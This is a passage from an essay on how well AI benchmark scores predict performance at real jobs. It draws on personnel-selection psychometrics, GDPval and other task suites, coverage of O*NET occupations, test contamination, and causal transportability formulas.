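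Suppose a question has *a* = 1 for everyone, but *b* is 0 for people and 1 for language models, perhaps because answering it requires reading a diagram. A person with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model with the same ability has a 50% chance. An examiner who used the human difficulty for the model would estimate its ability as 0. If every question were harder for models by the same amount, the test could still rank models against each other, but it would underrate all of them relative to people.

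Personality questionnaires give some of the clearest evidence that invariance can fail. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a set of these questionnaires to 56 language models and compared the answers with those of large human samples. Questionnaires often include reversed statements, so that a talkative person should agree with "I talk a lot" and disagree with "I tend to keep quiet". According to a summary of their results in *GYROval* (2026), people's average answers to the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. The models' correlated at +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with the statements also agreed more with their opposites. Response bias of this kind accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's.

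Researchers disagree about how strict the requirement should be. *GYROval* lists several who study cross-cultural differences and think full invariance is too strict, and notes that the human survey behind its own test doesn't achieve it across populations. But a questionnaire on which models agree with opposite statements fails even a lenient standard.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 language models' test scores with their behaviour. They gave the models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then a related everyday task for each: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving, and advising on moral dilemmas.

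The questionnaires passed one of the standard checks. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, as theory and human studies predict. The questionnaires did worse on another check, which reversed the order of the answer options. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, gave the same answer on the sexism questionnaire only 19% of the time after the reversal.

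The scores also did not predict behaviour. The correlations between questionnaire and task were all weakly positive or negative, and those for sexism and racism were negative. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, but its letters for women used many words such as "warm" and "generous", which can count against a candidate in hiring. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. They used only one task per trait and judged the letters by counting stereotyped words, so other tasks might give different results.

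These questionnaires measure attitudes, and a model has less room to agree with everything on a test that has correct answers. Still, the questionnaires correlated with each other as expected but failed to predict what the models did. Accounting benchmarks could likewise correlate with each other but fail to predict how well models do accounting work.

### What personnel selection found about people

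Employers have long checked whether test scores predict job performance. They test applicants, hire some of them and later compare their scores with a criterion, usually supervisors' ratings. The correlation between the two is the test's criterion validity.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, combined the results of 85 years of research on selection methods. They put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51 and that of work sample tests, in which an applicant does a piece of the job, at 0.54. Many psychologists concluded that general mental ability tests strongly predicted performance in almost any job.

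Both figures include a correction for range restriction. An employer can observe the performance only of the people it hired. If it hired the top scorers, their scores lie close together, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all applicants. The usual correction for direct selection on the test is

*ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *r* is the observed correlation and *u* is how many times more widely the scores vary among applicants than among employees. An observed correlation of 0.30 with *u* = 1.5 becomes about 0.43.

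Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier researchers had applied such corrections too widely. In many of the original studies, employees took the test for research and had not been hired on the basis of it, so their scores should not have been much closer together than applicants' scores. When Sackett and colleagues removed the corrections they considered unjustified, most of the estimates fell.

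| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that current employees are a selected group too. Their employer chose them, perhaps by education or an interview, and some of the weaker ones have since left. Leaving their results uncorrected could therefore make the tests seem to predict performance less well than they do. Many of the old studies did not record how widely applicants' scores varied, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

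A correlation of 0.51 means that test scores account for 26% of the variation in rated performance, while 0.31 means about 10%. Even the higher correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, although researchers have decades of data and understand test-takers' abilities fairly well.

Which estimate to use also depends on its purpose. An employer choosing among applicants needs the correlation among applicants, so the correction makes sense. A firm choosing an AI system can pick only from current systems, so if their scores are close together, it needs the low correlation among them. A correlation corrected to cover five years of releases would be useful to a forecaster instead.

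### The equivalent study for AI

A comparable study would give one task suite to many AI systems, have the same systems do real jobs, and measure how well their scores predicted their job performance. Each part of this design would help prevent a mistake described above.

The systems would have to be distinct. Ten versions of one model, fine-tuned in slightly different ways, would provide little more information than one. There would also have to be many systems. If the correlation among 12 systems were 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from −0.10 to 0.83, so the true correlation could be zero. With 50 systems, it would run from 0.26 to 0.68. Few buyers have 50 serious candidates, so researchers would probably have to combine several release periods and calculate the correlation within each.

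The measure of work performance would have to be independent of the test suite. For example, clients could decide whether to accept each piece of work without knowing which system had produced it or how that system had scored. If the same AI grader marked both the test and the work, a system whose output matched the grader's biases would do well on both.

Researchers would have to hold out some occupations. They might fit the relation between scores and accepted work in accounting, design and law, publish a prediction for insurance and logistics, and only then collect the results there. They should also compare this prediction with one based on release date alone, which would have been more accurate in the invented data above.

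Kearns tested a new method for predicting scores on held-out tasks, fitting it on the weakest 80% of models and testing it on the strongest 20%. The method had a lower average error than an established one (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of 19 tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The study predicted only test scores, not performance at work.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* used market demand for models as a criterion from outside testing, and found that more capable versions attracted more demand on either of its two indices. Demand is closer to usefulness than a test score is, but customers also read benchmark tables, so some may have chosen a model because of its score.

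In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which comes closest to a direct check, Hong (2026) describes a test of six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. A top score on a general index therefore does not show that a system's work is good enough for an employer. Six models and one employer are too few to estimate how well the index predicts how systems rank at work.

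### How training toward a test weakens its predictions

Test scores can predict performance at work for several years and then become less predictive because developers have learned to raise them. The simplest case is contamination, in which test questions or answers end up in the training data and the model can recall them. Developers can also train on tasks that imitate the test without using its questions. Reynolds makes the general point that a capability that predicts an outcome in one population may not predict it when the system or setting changes.

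If training toward the suite raised every new system's score by 15 points without improving its work, the ranking of the new systems would not change. But predictions made from those scores with the line from the invented example would overestimate the share of accepted jobs by about 7 percentage points.

Unequal inflation also makes the ranking less accurate. Suppose scores had a correlation of 0.8 with performance at work before anyone trained toward the suite. If developers then raise scores by amounts that vary as widely as the original scores and are unrelated to ability, the correlation falls to 0.8/√2, or about 0.57.

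Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) found signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of bug reports from real software projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, they gave models only the text of a report and asked which file contained the bug. The best accuracy was 76% on the benchmark's own reports, but only 53% on reports from projects outside it. The models weren't given the code, so they were probably relying on memorized training data. They may have memorized information about well-known projects in general rather than these particular bugs. That would be less of a problem for a programmer who works on the same projects.

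In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how training toward a leaderboard affects a model's scores. The leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Adding conversations from the site to a model's training data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did not improve its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers also found that Meta had tried 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of 27 results inflates a score even without extra training, because some versions will score well by chance.

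Training a system toward a test can improve its work as well as its scores, just as coaching can improve pupils' schoolwork. If the training has made the system better at the job, we would expect clients to accept more of its work as its scores rise. New questions help with contamination, but if the format stays the same, a system that has practised it still has an advantage. A firm relying on last year's relation between scores and work would have to check it again on its own jobs with this year's systems.

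## Which parts of an occupation do test tasks cover?

Even when a system has not been trained toward a test, the test can leave out most of the job. To find out how much is missing, researchers need a description of the whole job, which they usually take from O\*NET for American occupations.

### How O\*NET describes an occupation

O\*NET has 1,016 occupations and nearly 18,800 tasks, though researchers often use fewer occupations because some lack data. It lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including drafting legal documents, analysing the probable outcomes of cases and supervising legal assistants. Workers rate each task's importance from one to five and report how often they do it, from yearly or less to hourly or more. A task is core if at least 67% of workers consider it relevant and its importance averages at least 3, and supplemental otherwise. O\*NET also describes occupations in more general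 terms, including 41 work activities such as "Getting Information".

None of these ratings measures time. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, point out that barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as very important, but probably spend far longer cutting hair. Frequency is a poor substitute for time. Suppose a bookkeeper answers ten three-minute queries a day and does one three-hour reconciliation. The reconciliation takes six times as long as all the queries together, even though she answers queries ten times as often.

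The share of working time that goes to task *i* is

*f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

where *f* is how many times a day workers do a task, *d* is how long it takes each time, and the sum runs over all the occupation's tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took *f* from O\*NET. To estimate *d*, they had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer, then solved for durations that fitted these judgements and added up to a normal working day. They also collected data from workers in several occupations as a check.

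Weighting tasks by time can considerably change the estimated share of an occupation that AI could help with. A well-known method from Eloundou and colleagues classifies 44% of massage therapists' tasks as exposed to AI, meaning roughly that a language model could help with them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks, such as keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists, take up only 16% of a therapist's working time.

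A list of tasks also doesn't show the order in which workers do them. A lawyer considers a case's prospects before deciding whether to draft anything, but O\*NET lists the two tasks without linking them. It includes coordination tasks such as supervising legal assistants, but doesn't show that a late draft from an assistant holds up everyone else. Workers mostly rate tasks already on the list, so tacit duties, such as knowing which client never reads email, are easily missed.

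### How to sample a job

Employers who design work sample tests need content validity, which means the tasks they choose must represent the whole job well. Cronbach and Meehl described the usual procedure, which is to define the whole set of cases of interest and then sample from it systematically. Psychologists define that set for a job through job analysis. They observe and interview people who do the job, list their duties, and ask how often each one comes up and how much it matters. The test designer then draws tasks from the list.

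Suppose a job analysis shows that a firm's bookkeepers spend half their time reconciling accounts, 30% chasing missing documents and 20% explaining figures to clients. Ten reconciliations copied from the firm's own files would make a very realistic test of half the job. Five reconciliations, three exercises with missing documents and two client calls would match the job much better, even if each exercise was a little less realistic.

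This kind of justification depends on how the designer chose the tasks, so it can be established before anyone takes the test. It doesn't guarantee that scores will predict performance, as Sackett and colleagues' low estimate for work sample tests shows.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

Many makers of AI task suites start from tasks they can easily collect, but OpenAI started from occupations when it built GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then looked in each for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations rather than 45 because retail trade contributed only four.

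For GDPval, OpenAI had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. Since the weights don't include time, an occupation could qualify even if its workers spent most of the day on non-digital work. Registered nurses qualified, and OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a nursing care plan as an example of the work GDPval draws on. A high score on such tasks is evidence that a model can do the paperwork in nursing, but little evidence that it can do the rest of the job.

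Next, OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in the occupation (14 on average), accepting fewer than 10% of applicants. The professionals wrote requests based on their own work, attached any files needed and supplied a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Reviewers checked each task five times on average, and an AI model flagged tasks that seemed too simple, such as those that would take five minutes. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and half of them would take a professional at least four hours.

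By the standards of job analysis, the occupations were chosen more systematically than the tasks within them. The professionals wrote tasks from experience and then matched them to O\*NET's list, instead of drawing them from the list in proportion to time or importance. Reviewers rated the tasks 4.43 out of 5 for representativeness, which is good evidence that each task is typical. But thirty typical tasks can still misrepresent an occupation's mix of work, as the ten typical reconciliations did in the bookkeeping test.

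OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the results people usually cite come from these. They involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 work activities (63%), but only 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks (14%). Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval covers most work activities for its occupations, which readers could easily misread as saying that it covers most of the work.

### GDPval's results

Professionals from the same occupation graded the 220 tasks by ranking finished products without being told whether a person or an AI model had made them. They may sometimes have guessed the source, since output from the model Grok occasionally included the model's name. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. When two professionals judged the same work, they agreed 71% of the time.

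When the benchmark launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders judging 47.6% of its products to be as good as the professional's or better. This figure isn't the share of the work it could do, because a product can lose the comparison and still be usable. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing products, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic.

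A win doesn't show how much time a firm would save, either. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time a professional would need to try the model once, check the result and redo the task if the result wasn't good enough:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* the time for checking, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time a professional needs for the whole task. *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a professional, so *M* was about 4 minutes, and its win rate was 39%. The total is roughly 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. The estimate leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the professional misses. It also pessimistically assumes that the professional must redo from scratch every product that fails to win.

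Scores have since risen a lot. LLM Reference's results page, *GDPval*, lists a score of 84.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which seems to be the highest percentage published so far. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model had set a record.

Newer models would probably do better, but developers now often report a different measure on GDPval's tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The difference between two models' Elo ratings corresponds to how often one is expected to beat the other. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated about 1,748 and GPT-5.5 about 1,494, so on the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.6 Sol should win about 81% of comparisons between them.

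Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* sets its scale by giving one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1,600. A higher rating is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how a model compares with a professional, so nobody can convert it into a share of tasks on which the model matches an accountant or a nurse.

### What GDPval leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that depend on a lot of tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Excluding communication leaves out a large part of many of the 44 occupations. Customer service representatives, estate agents and social workers, for example, spend much of their time talking to people.

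GDPval's tasks are also one-shot, meaning the model gets one request and submits one product. It can't ask questions or revise a draft after client feedback. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer, who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, whereas in GDPval someone has already made that decision.

The requests contain nearly all the necessary context. Professionals rated 89% of them as well specified, with about as much detail as they would expect at work. This suggests that the requests are realistic, but that the test tasks leave out the work that leads up to a clear request.

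In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and had particular trouble working out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so the size of the drop isn't comparable with the main results, but the drop shows that the full requests made the work easier.

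### How much of the economy do test suites cover?

GDPval is only one suite, and others might fill the gaps. For its October 2026 map, Mercor combined 29 suites, including its own, and checked which O\*NET tasks they cover. It chose suites that require a system to do the work rather than answer questions about it, with realistic, economically valuable tasks that the best models had not yet mastered. An AI model then read each test prompt and tagged it with every O\*NET task that seemed to match. Mercor counts an O\*NET task as covered if at least five prompts match it.

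How broad the coverage looks depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Job families with at least one covered task | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| Occupations with at least one covered task | 208 of 923 | 23% |
| Tasks | 924 of 18,797 | 5% |
| Working hours | – | About 10% |

An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered. The 208 covered occupations average between four and five covered tasks each, while a typical occupation in O\*NET has about 20 tasks. The figure for working hours relies on time estimates from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which depend partly on a language model.

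Mercor earns its money by connecting experts with AI developers, so it stands to gain if developers decide they need tests in more occupations. It also left out suites that models have already mastered and capped the number of suites per job family, and both choices lower the count. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list of suites makes coverage look lower than it is, and calls the results provisional.

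*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), an academic study with no such business behind it, also found large gaps. It mapped 43 suites with 72,342 tasks. It too used an AI model to do the matching, an approach Mercor adopted from it. Two people checked a sample of 90 tasks and judged about 90% of the matches correct. The two studies could still share errors that come from using AI to match short task descriptions.

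Wang and colleagues report that the suites cover 56.5% of work domains, which corresponds to 13 of 23 job families. This figure is comparable to Mercor's 73% for job families, not its 5%. Their more useful finding is that the test tasks are spread unevenly. Most are in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management has 1.4% of the tasks and law 0.3%, even though 88% of the work in management and 70% in law is digital.

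Mercor's map, by contrast, includes five of law's seven occupations, so law looks well covered. The two results are compatible because a few dozen prompts can put an occupation on the map and still be a tiny fraction of all test tasks. Matching a prompt to an O\*NET task also shows only that the two are related. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a test suite can contain a simplified version of a task that lacks most of what makes the task difficult on the job.

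### Why testers choose some tasks first

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience". A test is easier to build when a short instruction describes the whole task and a program can check the answer. For a programming task, the tester can often run the code. Under GDPval's method, experts make nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and the average comparison took over an hour. Few research groups can pay for that each time a developer releases a model.

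On Mercor's map, tasks that AI could plausibly affect are also more likely to be covered if their occupation has a large total wage bill. Lawyers' tasks are heavily covered, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks hardly appear, although AI could affect them to a similar degree. OpenAI's selection rule for GDPval is designed to favour occupations with high total wages. Patwardhan and colleagues explain in a later version of their paper that they couldn't afford to collect tasks for every industry and occupation.

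Money alone doesn't explain which fields are tested most. Management is well paid and mostly digital, but it is not among the best-tested fields. Its goals are often vague and the results of a decision may take months to appear, so a tester would struggle to write down a management task and grade it. Dealing with coworkers and clients is hard to test for the same reasons, and Wang and colleagues found it nearly absent from the suites.

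Some testers leave occupations out on purpose. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP or from O\*NET is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Their suite covers eleven domains, including chip design and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance. This is a reasonable way to track the best models, but a score on the suite would be weak evidence of how well AI can do an insurance clerk's work.

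### Untested work is not failed work

Poor coverage leaves a claim about an occupation unsupported, but it isn't evidence that AI fails at the rest of the job. Suppose tests cover 10% of an occupation's working hours, and a system does acceptable work in 80% of those hours. Its success rate across the whole occupation could be anywhere from 8%, if it fails at all the untested work, to 98%, if it succeeds at all of it.

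The gap between the two limits is 90 percentage points, the same as the untested share of the hours. A better score on the tested tasks would raise both limits equally, so even a perfect score would leave them at 10% and 100%. Testing another 40% of the hours would cut the gap to 50 points, whatever the results. Reweighting the existing scores to match the occupation's mix of tasks doesn't provide results for untested tasks.

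AI may do worse on the untested part of an occupation, because testers prefer work that is digital, clearly specified and simple to check, and developers can train systems most easily on that same kind of work. But Mercor excluded test suites that the best models have mastered, so some tasks may be missing from its map because AI already does them well.

Showing that an AI system fails at a task usually requires trying it on that task. GPT-5's weaker results on shortened requests are evidence of this kind, as is Wang and colleagues' finding that AI systems struggled to find information and coordinate with others even on fairly simple tasks, although few test tasks involve other people. Some tasks need no test, such as giving a massage, which a language model can't do because it has no body. The suites on Mercor's map provide little evidence either way about most of the office work missing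 from it, so an employer who wants to know whether a system can do that work will have to try it.

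## Under what formal conditions can a result be carried to a new setting?

Most firms would rather try an AI system on a few jobs and rely on published results for the rest. Relying on those results makes sense only if something about them stays the same in the new setting. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out what has to stay the same and how to calculate the new result when it does.

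They considered how to carry a result from a randomised trial in one population to a second population that researchers can observe but not experiment on. They complained that most earlier writing on this problem listed "threats", meaning reasons a result might not carry over, and they wanted "licensing assumptions" under which it does.

### Seeing and doing

Their method starts from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect.

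Suppose *x* is who gets a task (an AI system or a person), *y* is whether the finished work is acceptable, and *z* is whether the task is clear. Unclear tasks are harder, so there is an arrow from *z* to *y*. If staff look at a task before deciding who should do it, there is also an arrow from *z* to *x*.

The arrow from *z* to *x* makes office records misleading. Say an office has 30 clear tasks and 70 unclear ones, and the system does acceptable work on 90% of clear tasks and 40% of unclear ones. Staff give it all the clear tasks and ten of the unclear ones. It succeeds on 27 clear tasks and 4 unclear ones, which is 31 out of 40, or about 78%. This is P(*y* | *x*), the probability of acceptable work among the tasks staff gave the system.

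If staff had given the system all 100 tasks, it would have succeeded on 27 + 28 = 55, so P(*y* | do(*x*)) = 0.55. The do-operator represents an intervention that sets *x* to a fixed value, replacing whatever normally determines it, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Test suites and randomised trials estimate P(*y* | do(*x*)) because the tester assigns the tasks or treatments.

### Age in Los Angeles and New York

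In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment *x* on an outcome *y* in each age group *z*. They want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where the population is older on average and nobody has run a trial.

The answer depends on how the cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim turn the causal diagram into a selection diagram by adding selection variables, which point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between the two populations. In this example, the selection variable S points only to age. The missing arrow from S to the outcome represents the crucial assumption that, on average, 70-year-olds in New York respond to the treatment as 70-year-olds in Los Angeles do.

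Let P stand for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for those in New York. The rules of probability allow us to split the New York result by age, with the sum running over the age groups:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P\*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z* | do(*x*)).

Treating people doesn't change their age, so the last factor is simply New York's age distribution:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P\*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*).

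Nobody knows New York's age-specific results. But S affects the outcome only through age, so they equal those from Los Angeles:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*).

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from a census. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula. Demographers have reweighted results this way for about a century, and the diagram makes explicit when the reweighting is right.

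### The same formula for an AI system

Here *x*, *y* and *z* are the same as in the office example, but the test suite replaces Los Angeles and the job replaces New York. The figures are invented.

| Kind of task | Success rate | Share of suite | Share of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Unclear | 40% | 20% | 70% |

The system's score on the suite is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. On the job, the formula gives 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. The system does equally well on each kind of task in both settings, so the whole 25-point drop comes from the different mix of tasks. Suites can easily lean towards clear tasks, as GDPval did. Professionals mostly rated its requests as well specified.

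We find the effect of giving the work to the system instead of a person by applying the formula to both. If people succeed on 95% of clear tasks and 80% of unclear ones, they score 92% on the suite and 84.5% on the job. The system is therefore 12 percentage points worse than people on the suite and 29.5 points worse on the job.

All of this assumes that a clear task at the firm is as easy for the system as a clear task in the suite. If the firm's tasks are also longer, and length affects success, then *z* must include length, and the suite must provide a success rate for each combination of clarity and length. Six features with three levels each produce 729 combinations, more than four times the 160 tasks in APEX-Accounting.

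### A proxy for age

In the second example, neither city's data include age. The researchers know only people's language skills, which vary with age but affect neither the treatment nor the outcome. They find that skills differ between the cities.

Suppose the cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier. The right formula is then

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = P(*y* | do(*x*)),

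which means using the Los Angeles result unchanged. Reweighting by skill would introduce an error, because New Yorkers at a given skill level differ in age from people in Los Angeles at the same level. If New Yorkers are in fact older, the unchanged result may be wrong. The data can't distinguish these two situations, because they don't include age. Researchers have to know why skills differ.

A firm could make this mistake by using the length of a request as a proxy for its clarity. Suppose half the requests are clear in both the suite and the firm, and the system would succeed on 65% in either place. In the suite, half the requests are long, and 80% of the long requests are clear, compared with 20% of the short ones. The system therefore succeeds on 80% of long requests and 50% of short ones. At the firm, people write long requests out of habit, so 90% are long, but still only half are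 clear. Reweighting the suite's results by length predicts a success rate of 77%, but the true rate is still 65%.

### A variable on the causal path

In the third example, the treatment affects *z*, and *z* affects the outcome. Medical researchers often use such a variable as a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured result that stands in for one that is slow or expensive to observe. For example, they can measure cholesterol instead of heart disease. Once they do, drug makers look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, so its distribution among patients may change.

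Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the two populations differ only in how the treatment changes the marker. They also assume that no hidden factor affects both who takes the treatment and the marker. The formula is then

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z* | *x*).

The weights now come from people in the target who took the treatment, not from everyone there.

For AI, *z* could be an automatic grader's verdict on a draft, and *y* could be whether the client accepts the draft. Suppose that in an earlier study 60% of the system's drafts passed the grader, and clients accepted 80% of those that passed and 30% of those that failed, or 60% of all drafts. Another firm tries the system on some of its own work, and 90% of the drafts pass. The formula gives a predicted acceptance rate of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%, which the firm can calculate without waiting for its clients' decisions.

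The formula for age would give a different result. If people write most of the firm's drafts and 70% of all drafts pass, weighting by that overall rate would predict only 65%. The overall rate mostly reflects drafts written by people, but the prediction is meant to cover the system's drafts.

The 75% prediction also requires a pass to predict acceptance as well as it did before. If the pass rate rose because developers trained the system to satisfy the grader, clients may accept fewer than 80% of the passing drafts. S would then also point to the outcome, and the formula would no longer apply.

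### The general criterion

Pearl and Bareinboim define a causal effect as transportable if its value in the second population can be computed from observations and experiments in the first and observations in the second. The answer must be the same for every set of mechanisms that fits the selection diagram.

To check this, an analyst writes the effect in the target as P(*y* | do(*x*), *s*), where *s* marks the target population, and tries to rewrite it using the do-calculus. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) sets out the three rules. Roughly, the first lets the analyst drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome given everything else. The second lets the analyst replace "do(*x*)" with an observed *x* where no hidden factor distorts the comparison. The third lets the analyst drop an action that has no effect. In the age example, the third rule removed the treatment from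 the age distribution, and the first allowed results from Los Angeles to replace those from New York. In the surrogate example, the second rule allowed the weights to come from observation.

The effect is transportable if the analyst can rewrite it as an expression in which no term contains both *s* and "do". The analyst can then estimate the terms with "do" from the trial and the terms with *s* from observations of the target. A term with both would require an experiment in the target, which nobody has run.

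Often a simpler test is enough. The analyst checks whether some set of measured features, all fixed before treatment, blocks every path from S to the outcome once *x* is set. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible. If there is one, reweighting by those features, as in the age example, gives the correct effect in the new setting.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a formula for carrying over a result whenever one exists. If none exists, the procedure returns the part of the diagram that prevents it, and no amount of data of the same kinds will help without further assumptions. The theory allows any variable to change the size of the effect, so an analyst who can rule out some of these interactions may be able to carry over more results.

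These results are stronger than general evidence that a system is robust, but they apply only to causal claims, so they can't establish whether a score measures judgement. Reynolds argues that a claim about a causal effect in the target setting should have to meet the results' requirements.

### Work with no counterpart in the test

Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning that the test suite must include every kind of task in the job. Suppose client calls make up a quarter of the job, the suite contains none, and the system averages 55% on the rest. Its success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from about 41% (0.75 × 55%), if it fails every call, to about 66%, if it succeeds on every call. Reporting 55% for the whole job assumes that the system also succeeds on 55% of calls.

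Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the firm is confident that the system does no better on calls than on unclear tasks, where it succeeds 40% of the time, the upper limit falls to about 51%.

A new setting may also combine features that were never tested together. Suppose a system succeeds on 40% of tasks in an office with messy records and nobody to ask, and on 80% in an office with clean records and a helpful colleague. A third office has clean records but no colleague. The 40-point gain could come from the records, the colleague or both. If the two effects add up and neither is harmful, the success rate in the third office could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If we also know that neither adds more than 30 points, the range is 50% to 70%. Running more tasks in the first two offices would make their scores more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

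Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, developed a general method for assessing whether results carry over to a new setting and applied it to trials of small loans in seven countries. They predicted the loans' effect on household revenue in one country from the trials in the other six. They described lending conditions with nine variables, covering interest rates, loan sizes, promotion and combinations of these, but six countries allow only five independent comparisons. Even knowing all six effects exactly would therefore not determine the effect in the seventh country.

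Limiting the size of each term's influence did not settle whether the loans would raise or lower revenue in Bosnia or Morocco, and neither did also assuming that costlier credit doesn't increase the benefit. Adding the assumption that no squared or combined term matters more than any single feature narrowed the estimated range for Bosnia to between 37 and 127 revenue units. The actual trial there had found 80. Morocco's trial had found almost the same effect, 81, but the estimated range for Morocco still ran from −1,653 to 4,763. Morocco's combination of lending conditions was much less like those found elsewhere.

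The Bosnian prediction is fragile. Its range runs from about −1,070 to 1,407 once sampling error is included, and under a milder version of the last assumption the effect could be positive or negative. Adding the assumptions separately at least shows that the positive result depends on the last one and does not come from the trials alone.

### When the workplace changes how success comes about

Reweighting can fail even when overlap is complete, because the system's success rates may differ at work. Suppose the system can ask a colleague what an unclear request means, and its success rate on unclear tasks rises from 40% to 70%. It would then succeed on 76% of the job instead of the predicted 55%. If the firm's old records are full of errors, the system's success rate on clear tasks might instead fall from 90% to 60%, which would bring the total down to 46%. The suite contains no information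 about either change, so reweighting its results can't reveal them.

In the diagram, S now points directly to success. If the testers had anticipated the first problem, they could have prevented it by running some of the tasks with a colleague available. Whether a colleague was available would then be part of *z*, with separate success rates for each case, and the firm could reweight by it.

Good results in several settings don't prove that results in the next one will be similar. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with three classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. One had error rates of 1% and 4% in two settings but 49% in a third. It combined the observed causes of the answer with a clue to a hidden cause, and that clue was almost always right in the first two settings but no better than a coin toss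 in the third. Another classifier used only the observed causes and had a 20% error rate in all three settings. Someone who saw only the first two settings would have preferred the first classifier. The paper also provides a way to calculate the worst error rate compatible with the data and the causal diagram.

A firm that already uses the system may not need the suite. If it gives the system tasks regardless of their difficulty, its own records show the success rate, even if S points at success. But if staff have unrecorded reasons for choosing which tasks to give it, the recorded rate may be misleading, and a suite from a setting where success comes about differently can't correct it.

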